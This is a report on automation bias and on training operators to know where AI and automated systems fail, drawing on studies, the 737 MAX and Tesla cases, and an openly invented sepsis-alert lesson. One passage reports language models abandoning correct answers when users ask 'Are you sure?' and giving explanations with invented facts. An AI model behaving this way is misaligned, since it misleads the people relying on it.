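The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because the task wasn't important. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised they had stopped paying attention only when something went visibly wrong, such as a chatbot citing an article that didn't exist.

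### Why a reliable system's errors are harder to catch

Suppose an officer reviews 40 AI-drafted letters a day, and one letter in 400 contains a serious error. The officer will see one about every ten working days. If a careful check takes three minutes, the officer spends 20 hours checking for each error. After a week or two without finding any, the officer may well think it reasonable to skim the letters. The officer also sees too few errors to learn what they have in common.

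Research on visual search suggests that people miss rare errors even when they keep looking. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of images. They missed 7% of common targets and 30% of rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also more likely to miss rare targets.

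Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people's ability to distinguish a target from its surroundings stays about the same, but they need more evidence before they report one. A leading theory adds a second threshold, which is how long they search before giving up. Feedback can make the problem worse, because each confirmation that there was nothing to find strengthens the expectation that there will be nothing next time. In earlier experiments, however, a short run of frequent targets with feedback made people readier to report the rare ones that followed.

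Those participants were searching images, so applying the results to people who check an AI system's work is an inference. More direct evidence comes from a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose own experiment appears below. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

A more reliable system can let fewer errors through overall even if its user misses a larger share of them. If 10% of letters contained an error and the officer missed 7% of those, 7 bad letters in every 1,000 would go out. If one letter in 400 contained an error and the officer missed 30% of those, fewer than one bad letter in every 1,000 would go out. Even if the officer stopped checking entirely, only two or three would.

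The greater danger is that the officer's habits depend on the average error rate, while the real rate varies. The model might be wrong in one letter in 400 overall, but in one in ten letters about a newly introduced rule or written after an unannounced update. The officer would then read these letters with habits learned from hundreds of good ones, even though they need much closer reading.

### When correcting an error takes effort

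The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when doing so takes extra work. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found that the extra work also had a benefit.

Participants were online workers who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

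- whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus

The last seven figures, four of which were wrong, determined the participants' scores. Those who had to enter a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong.

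The bonus had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75 and most participants had little chance of winning it. The first three figures made no difference either, which is surprising because the International AI Safety Report says early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Three examples may have been too few to change people's expectations.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. On average, participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so they don't seem to have slowed down when something was wrong.

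A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical ones were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 57%. Scepticism would be much less useful with a system that is nearly always right.

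### How advice pulls an expert's estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. This estimate matters for treatment because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

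The AI was a working model trained on images from only one of the study's three collections. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because of dataset shift.

The average error in the experts' estimates fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since the AI round always came second.

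The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert moved to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. An AI can therefore improve the average estimate and still do harm near the threshold where a decision changes.

Those 38 cases are 7% of all assessments. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. The total includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the risk to a correct judgement when the AI is wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have changed their minds anyway after two weeks.

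The AI's estimate also acted as an anchor, a number that pulls a person's own judgement towards it. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the compromise moves a correct estimate to the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

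Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that runs from 0 to 1, and found an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Moving halfway towards another estimate is sensible if both estimates are equally good and were made independently. But the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although not as far.

The AI led experts to overturn a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but there were so few cases that this difference could be due to chance.

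### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance can be just as harmful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Under-reliance also appears in experiments. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on a diagnostic system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies, so they fall further short of making the best use of it. This is consistent with the research on complacency, because the same person can dismiss correct advice that conflicts with their own opinion and also miss an error in a case they never looked at closely.

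Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They measured reliance in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

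| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study defined it | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows show percentages of all the rounds analysed, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about an 18% chance.

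Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice didn't make them more willing to take correct advice. However, the second row probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. The study counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of rounds analysed suggests that it included rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. If so, it counted people who kept an answer that was already right as rejecting correct advice. Cadets did better in practice, so fewer of them probably had a wrong answer to change. A fairer test would include only people whose first answer was wrong.

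The evidence that the cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but their training may not be the reason. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and AI knowledge. Still, the cadets were volunteers who took part in 2025, three years after the public, and the groups could differ in other ways. The experiment also measured only commission errors, because participants couldn't revise their answers in rounds without advice.

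Cadets did pay more attention than the public to how well the source of the advice had been tested. Across AI and human sources, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public's figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

### Why a measure must count both kinds of error

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how well people use AI must measure whether they leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. Otherwise, a person could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Two rates are needed:

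over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose two officers, one cautious and one trusting, review a system's yes-or-no recommendations. Rejecting a recommendation means choosing the opposite.

| | Cautious officer | Trusting officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 2% |
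| Wrong decisions per 1,000 if the system is wrong 5% of the time | 200 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 if the system is wrong 50% of the time | 200 | 310 |

A test that counted only the errors each officer caught would always favour the cautious one. But when the system is wrong 5% of the time, it would make only 50 wrong decisions alone. The cautious officer's review raises that number to 200, while the trusting officer's lowers it slightly. When the system is wrong half the time, the cautious officer is the better reviewer.

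The two kinds of error also rarely do equal harm, so an organisation should report their rates separately and decide how much weight to give each, as a hospital does when it sets the threshold for an alert.

Trying to stop users from rejecting correct recommendations can lead them to accept more wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

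### Expertise, workload and accountability

Studies disagree about how much expertise helps. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts, while Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, pathologists with more than 15 years of experience gave it about 0.17 less weight than those with less than five, although the least experienced group had only two participants.

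*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own fields, while five of the nine that did used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. But the experts also knew more and had more realistic tasks, so these studies can't show which difference mattered.

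Knowledge affects which errors a person can recognise, as the emissions experiment showed with the accounting rules. Confidence is a less reliable guide to whether someone will catch errors. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those more confident while using it relied on it more. Having the AI also raised their average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5. A supervisor therefore shouldn't treat an operator's confidence as evidence of careful checking.

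The evidence on workload is also mixed. Competing tasks are central to Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of complacency, but other researchers have found automation bias in people with only one task, perhaps because the output was difficult to verify. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which reliance fell. They note that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from a long queue of cases, which may affect people differently from a ten-second countdown.

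There is less evidence about accountability. The International AI Safety Report lists it, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect the size of automation bias. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high, but that is only their own account. The small bonus in the emissions experiment didn't help, but a chance of extra money differs from having to justify a decision to a supervisor.

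The effect of accountability may also depend on what people expect to be blamed for. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. A caseworker who approves a forged claim can say the software didn't flag it, but one who overrides a flag has to defend that choice. If managers review only the overrides, caseworkers have a reason to accept every flag and little reason to look for problems the software missed.

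## What should operators learn before they rely on a system?

Operators rarely learn a system's weaknesses from experience alone, so system-specific training teaches them in advance where the system succeeds and fails in their own setting. Some of the most detailed evidence about what this training should include comes from pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples.

### What pathologists wanted to know

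Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists asked about the system's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view (such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely) and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, which is easier to interpret if you know the colleague's standards and habits.

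*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same Google team turned these requests into training for 20 pathologists. At first, the developers couldn't answer some of the pathologists' questions. They couldn't say how well the system handled crushed tissue, for example, because nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. When the team asked an engineer from another project what inputs a model used, the answer was "images and metadata". The team got a much more useful answer by asking what information a doctor would normally consider that the model didn't receive, such as how the disease had progressed.

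The pathologists couldn't tell from accuracy figures what to do, because they didn't know how often they made the same errors themselves. The team compared the system with general pathologists and found that it was better at distinguishing the two lowest grades of cancer, which pathologists tended to grade too high. In the training, pathologists were therefore taught to consider the system's suggestion carefully if they were unsure between grades 1 and 2 and it chose grade 1.

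Many participants called this rule the most useful part of the training. Everyone received a short summary each week for eight weeks, yet only 9 of the 17 who completed the final survey mentioned the rule. With the system's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups were about equal, at 71% and 69%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the survey answers, so it can't establish that remembering the rule caused the improvement. People who pay more attention to training may also use the system more carefully.

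### What the training should cover

Operators first need to know the system's intended use and its limits, because the screen may not show when they have gone beyond them. For example, a nurse who moves to a children's ward may see no sign that the hospital tested the alert only on adults. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes ways to measure whether people are ready to work with an AI system, and suggests listing "regions-of-no-use", where nobody should trust its recommendations.

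Operators need results from local cases within the system's intended use, since a supplier's figures may come from very different patients. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about a system that assesses how stroke patients move. Besides performance figures, the interviewees wanted a benchmark, an account of the practical benefits and a chance to try the system. For most operators, the best benchmark is how well staff do the same job without the system.

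Training should describe the conditions in which the system performs worse and how to recognize them. It should also cover errors that look bizarre to people. The prostate system sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. An operator who hasn't been warned about such errors may dismiss the whole system after seeing one, even if it is usually reliable.

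Operators should know what information the system doesn't receive, because this helps them interpret a disagreement with it. If a patient's daughter says he has been confused since breakfast and the alert system has no access to that fact, the nurse has a good reason to act on the daughter's report despite a low score. The nurse has less reason to override the system when working from the same numbers with only a different impression of them.

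Operators should also learn what a system's scores and thresholds mean. A score of 40 out of 100 may not mean a 40% risk, and operators should know which errors the threshold is meant to avoid. The pathologists in the Google project minded missed tumours more than false alarms, because they could review a false alarm but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour. The developers adjusted the system accordingly. An operator who knows about such a choice will expect false alarms and is less likely to think the system is broken.

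Operators need a way to check outputs that is quick enough to use and doesn't depend on the system being right. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu warn that language models often apologise and change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" A housing officer should therefore check a deadline in the published rules instead of questioning the chatbot. Asking for an explanation can also mislead operators, because people may find one convincing even when it contains contradictions or invented facts.

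Operators should learn rules for when to follow the system as well as when to override it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics. Clinicians with access to the tool made fewer errors, but they sometimes ignored critical alerts. Reviewers judged that correct use of the tool could have prevented both deaths they examined. Training that only warned clinicians about the tool's limitations might have led them to ignore more alerts.

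Operators also need to know whom to tell when something goes wrong. A nurse who sees one missed case can't know whether it is a random error or part of a pattern, but someone who collects reports from ten wards might. Even the Google developers had to gather their knowledge of the system's odd errors from different engineers, because nobody had kept a central list.

Finally, operators should know which version they have learned about, because the old advice may no longer apply after an update.

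### An undisclosed function in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when operators don't know about part of a system. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, conventional non-AI software that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so repeatedly.

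Boeing left MCAS, software that could automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down, out of the pilots' manual and training. Pilots who flew the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to introduce. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots fought the nose-down movements for several minutes without knowing what was causing them, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the contributing factors.

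The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. So a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS, but they had to work out the right response under pressure.

The second crash suggests that the lack of information wasn't the only problem. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same kind of sensor failure switched it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the controls by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Written instructions hadn't prepared the crew for how hard the procedure would be at that speed. Before the aircraft could return to service, US regulators required Boeing to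 make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often it could activate. They also required simulator training for pilots.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the design philosophies of Boeing and Airbus and recommends that manufacturers clearly explain to existing users any departure from an established design. Experienced users may need that explanation most, because they have good reason to expect the new system to behave like the old one.

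### How Tesla drivers learn what their cars can't do

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving system can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise them at all times. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers usually learn about such features while using them, sometimes from written notes that come with a software update. Drivers don't have to read the notes or pass a test. Studies have found that people who learn only by driving can misunderstand or misuse such a system after just a few trips.

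Knowing the rules for using a system doesn't always stop operators from breaking them. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the system and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts.

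The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined nearly a thousand crashes in which drivers were reportedly using Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. The update came with an optional text summary but no training. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

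More recent inquiries concern specific situations that a driver could learn to watch for. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another inquiry, covering 2.88 million vehicles, after reports of cars running red lights and making illegal lane changes. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

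Drivers in Europe must now complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can use FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after an 18-month assessment that included 1.6 million kilometres of data from European roads (The Next Web, 2026). RDW emphasised that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. The relevant UN regulation requires manufacturers to educate drivers so that they don't misunderstand or overestimate such a system.

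*Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe* (Stumpf) describes a tutorial on the controls and interface, and a quiz that asks drivers to pick the image in which FSD is active and to say whether they are responsible while it is on. Both questions matter, but a driver could answer them correctly without knowing that low sun, fog or a red light might cause the system trouble.

After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Few of those drivers could have believed that sleeping was allowed, so a quiz about responsibility probably wouldn't have stopped them. Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the name Full Self-Driving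 (Supervised) in the US (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Such a report doesn't establish that the system caused the crash or that the driver misunderstood it, and redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. Seven EU countries have approved Tesla's assisted-driving system, according to Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?*. A vote on EU-wide approval could take place on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

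### A one-page lesson for a sepsis alert

To see what a better lesson might contain, suppose the made-up hospital from the first section has run a six-month silent trial on 4,000 adults, with the same error rates as before. All the figures, contact details and time limits below are invented, and a real hospital's doctors would have to set the clinical rules.

| Topic | Text of the lesson |
| --- | --- |
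| Where to use it | Adult general wards only. The hospital hasn't tested the alert on children, maternity patients or patients in intensive care. |
| Results in this hospital | Of 400 patients with sepsis, the alert caught 280 and missed 120. It flagged 1,000 patients, and 720 of them didn't have sepsis. Of the patients it didn't flag, 1 in 25 had sepsis. |
| The score | The alert goes off at 40. The score isn't a percentage. Of patients who scored 40 to 59, 1 in 5 had sepsis. Of those who scored 60 or more, about half did. |
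| What it can't see | Your examination, what the patient or family tells you, written notes, and blood results that the laboratory hasn't reported. |
| Failure case 1: surgery in the past two days | Surgery can raise the heart rate and white blood cell count. Only 1 alert in 11 was correct. Look for other signs of infection before you start the sepsis procedure. |
| Failure case 2: paracetamol in the past six hours | Paracetamol can hide a fever. The alert missed 48 of 100 patients with sepsis. Don't let its silence reassure you. |
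| Failure case 3: no blood count yet | The alert missed 36 of 80 patients with sepsis. If you suspect sepsis, ask for an urgent blood count and call a doctor without waiting for the result. |
| Other errors | Most errors don't fit any of these three cases. |
| How to check | Nurses: within 15 minutes of an alert, measure temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and check for confusion. Doctors: write down your own judgement before you look at the score. |
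| When to override | If a patient looks seriously ill, get help whatever the score. Never start antibiotics or cancel a test because of the score alone. |
| Whom to tell | Call the ward doctor about the patient. Call the alert team on extension 4100 about a wrong or missing alert. |
| Updates | This page covers version 2.1. If the screen shows a different version, ask the alert team for a new page. |

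The lesson gives counts because they are easier to use at the bedside than an AUROC. It also teaches doctors to write down their own judgement before they see the score, so that the score doesn't anchor them.

The page deliberately leaves out some results. The trial included only 32 patients who developed sepsis after recent surgery, too few to estimate precisely how many the alert misses. The figures for paracetamol and missing blood counts are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but they are precise enough to support the advice not to rely on the absence of an alert. The three failure cases account for at most 324 of the alert's 840 errors, or 39%, so the page must also warn staff about the rest. Without that warning, a nurse might assume that the alert is safe to follow whenever none of the three applies.

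### The practice exercise and the pass mark

After reading the page, each trainee works through 20 real cases from the silent trial. For each case, the trainee sees the patient's chart and bedside examination findings, and decides whether to start the sepsis procedure or keep observing. The software then shows whether the alert went off, and the trainee makes a final decision. The trainee then learns what happened to the patient and which failure case applied, if any.

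| Type of case | Number | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alert was right to go off or stay silent | 10 | At least 9 correct decisions |
| False alarm after surgery | 4 | At least 3 |
| Missed sepsis after paracetamol or without a blood count | 4 | All 4 |
| Error without a recognisable cue | 2 | Not scored |

The pass mark is stricter for missed sepsis because that error can be fatal. Trainees also have to follow the alert when it is right, so nobody can pass by rejecting everything. Lee uses a measure called the reliance slope for the same purpose:

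reliance slope = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

A trainee who barely passes accepts 9 of 10 correct outputs and could accept 3 of 10 wrong ones (one false alarm and the two without a cue), which gives a slope of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The slope is 0 for someone who always follows the alert (1 − 1) or always rejects it (0 − 0).

The two errors without a cue don't count towards the pass mark because the trainee had no way to recognise them. Passi and colleagues describe judging reliance by how likely the output was to be right, given what the person knew. By that standard, a trainee can make a sensible decision and still be wrong. The two cases still belong in the exercise because they remind trainees that the page doesn't cover everything.

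A test this short will misjudge some people. A trainee who would recognise 95% of missed sepsis cases in the long run has an 81% chance of getting all four right, while one who would recognise only 70% has a 24% chance. Anyone who fails should get more practice and a second attempt with new cases. No established standard exists for such a test. Lee lists when a user is ready to work with an AI system as an open question, so the hospital would have to defend its pass mark as a judgement about acceptable risk.

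Trainers also have to explain that the alert makes far more errors in the exercise than in real life. It was wrong about half of the practice cases but only 21% of the patients in the trial. A trainee who doesn't know this may trust the alert too little.

### When to train and who pays

According to Passi and colleagues, people form their ideas about a generative AI system early, and those ideas can last. This is a reason to train operators before they start using a system, but one of the pathologists found the material hard to absorb without seeing the tool in use. A hospital could therefore teach the one-page lesson and run the exercise in the week before the alert goes live, then discuss real cases from the wards in a short session a few weeks later.

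Practice cases need careful selection. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes choosing examples that cover the AI's strengths and weaknesses, especially where these complement the person's own. After each answer, trainees learn how they and the AI did and see what characterises similar cases, which should help them apply the lesson to new ones. Lee, Ng and colleagues propose letting health professionals explore such examples interactively in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (2024). Practice doesn't always help. It had no additional effect on one of the tasks tested in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023).

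Refreshers work best when they appear where people need the information. Half of the pathologists didn't mention the main rule despite weekly summaries, and one admitted they should have reread the material. The hospital could instead display the relevant advice with each alert, so that a nurse who opens an alert for a surgical patient sees that only 1 in 11 such alerts is correct. Staff could also repeat a few practice cases every six months, which would show whether they had forgotten any of the failure cases.

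After an update, the alert team can rerun the stored cases to see which failure modes have changed. Staff would then need a new page and a few new practice cases, but they wouldn't have to repeat the parts of the training that are still accurate.

If the hospital trains 200 nurses and 40 doctors for 45 minutes each, the training takes 180 hours of staff time. Two ten-minute refreshers a year add 80 hours, for a total of 260 hours in the first year, not counting the time to prepare the cases. For comparison, if each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the alert's 1,440 false alarms a year take 240 hours. A hospital that compares products only by their licence fees would overlook the staff time spent on both training and false alarms.

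If managers don't schedule paid time for training, nurses have to do it after their shifts or when they should be looking after patients. Updates can make training much more expensive, since four full sessions a year would take 720 hours. The hospital could negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to list known failure modes and pay for some of the retraining, which would also discourage unnecessary updates.

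### Does training shift the blame to users?

Critics can object that training lets a company sell a poor product and blame its users when it fails. If the hospital has taught a nurse that paracetamol can hide a fever, it can point to the training record after a missed case, even if the nurse was looking after 12 patients that night, and the supplier can say it disclosed the problem. Tesla's European quiz is open to this criticism, because one of its two questions requires drivers to acknowledge their responsibility and neither covers where the system fails.

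Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote the transport researcher David Zipper, who criticises American authorities for often blaming 94% of crashes solely on human error. He argues that this implies nobody else could have prevented them. NHTSA's findings on Autopilot illustrate the problem. The agency found that drivers misused the system, but also that its design did too little to prevent misuse.

The Google project is evidence that preparing to train users can also improve the system. When the team tried to write down the prostate system's weaknesses, it discovered that it hadn't measured many of them. Engineers then labelled difficult types of tissue, partly to improve the model and partly to tell users about its limits, and retrained it on cases that pathologists found difficult. But the developers were writing the training material themselves and could change the model. A hospital that buys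 an alert system can usually only report a problem, adjust the alert threshold or stop using the system.

The objection is a good argument against training staff instead of fixing the system. Before asking staff to remember a failure case, the hospital should report it to the supplier as a defect and look for a technical fix. For example, it could turn off the alert for the first two days after surgery, when only 1 in 11 alerts is correct, as long as staff monitor those patients another way. Training should cover the weaknesses that remain, and a named person should be responsible for trying to remove each one.

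Withholding the information wouldn't protect the nurse, who has to use the alert now, whether or not the supplier later fixes it. The hospital can instead limit how it uses the training record. After a missed case, investigators should find out whether the nurse had time to check the patient, whether the warning appeared on the screen and how often other trained staff miss similar cases. If many of them miss such cases, disciplining one nurse won't solve the problem.

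## Does teaching people where a particular system fails change what they do?

The one-page sepsis lesson works only if a nurse who has learned where the alert fails acts differently when such a case comes up. Researchers have tested whether people do this with other systems, including tools for air traffic control and image recognition. Most of the experiments were small, and most participants were students, online workers or volunteers who didn't do the job in real life.

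### Telling controllers when a tool is less reliable

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) tested air traffic controllers in a simulation. They used an automated tool to help them look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the simulation, one group received a small amount of training, which warned them that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

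The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as intended, but performed no better overall than the other group. They became more likely to report a conflict, whether or not there was one. A hypothetical example shows how this can leave overall performance unchanged. Suppose a controller sees 100 pairs of aircraft in conflict and 100 that aren't. Before training, the controller reports 70 of the real conflicts and 20 false ones. After training, the controller reports 80 real conflicts and 30 false ones. The controller is right about 150 of the 200 pairs both times. The shift might still be worthwhile, because missing a conflict can be much worse than reporting a false one.

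Although the training was about the tool's weaknesses, the trained controllers also said they were more likely in general to accept its judgments without question. That was mostly appropriate, because the tool was usually right. Perhaps knowing where it was weak made them more comfortable relying on it elsewhere.

Trust in the tool was related to accepting its judgments without question among untrained controllers, but not among trained ones. A hospital that checks its training by asking nurses how much they trust the alert could therefore learn little about how they use it.

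### Training that helped only when people were busy

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, found a clearer benefit. They tested 16 volunteers from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) research centre, none of whom had experience with tools for managing traffic flow. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to redirect five flights around a storm, choosing from six open routes for each flight. Routes with better weather, less congestion and shorter delays scored more points. Participants could look up these details, but each look-up took three seconds.

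In eight of the ten scenarios, a tool recommended one or three routes. It used either Algorithm X, which was reliable for eastbound flights and unreliable for westbound ones, or Algorithm Y, which was the reverse. All the participants learned that the tool's reliability would vary. Eight also saw three slides explaining when it would be reliable, and received a printed summary to keep beside them.

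The researchers varied the workload by adding side tasks, such as answering messages. The two groups chose equally good routes when there were few side tasks, but the trained group did better when there were many (*p* = 0.010). Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare could look up the alternatives and make up for a bad recommendation, whereas busy people had to depend more on the tool, and only the trained group knew when that was safe.

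Participants also rated the tool's recommendations from 1 to 10. The trained group's ratings averaged 7.2 when the tool was reliable and 4.0 when it wasn't, compared with 5.5 and 4.8 for the untrained group. The trained group also reported relying on the tool more when it was reliable, while the untrained group reported relying on it about equally in both cases.

This result matters for hospitals because knowing which alerts deserve less weight should help most on a crowded ward. A nurse with few patients can examine everyone, whatever the alert does. But the experiment had only eight people in each group, and the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had also made the rule hard to discover, so the experiment compared people who knew exactly when the tool would fail with people who could hardly have worked it out. Because the trained participants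 had the printed summary, the experiment doesn't show how well they would have remembered the rule without it.

Woroch and colleagues chose to teach the conditions for reliability instead of a percentage because of an earlier experiment by Wiegmann. Some of Wiegmann's participants agreed with an automated tool about as often as it was supposed to be right. If a tool is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with it on a random 80% of them will be right

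0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of the time. Always agreeing would give 80%. An accuracy figure alone can therefore lead people to reject outputs at random.

### People learn the failure they practise

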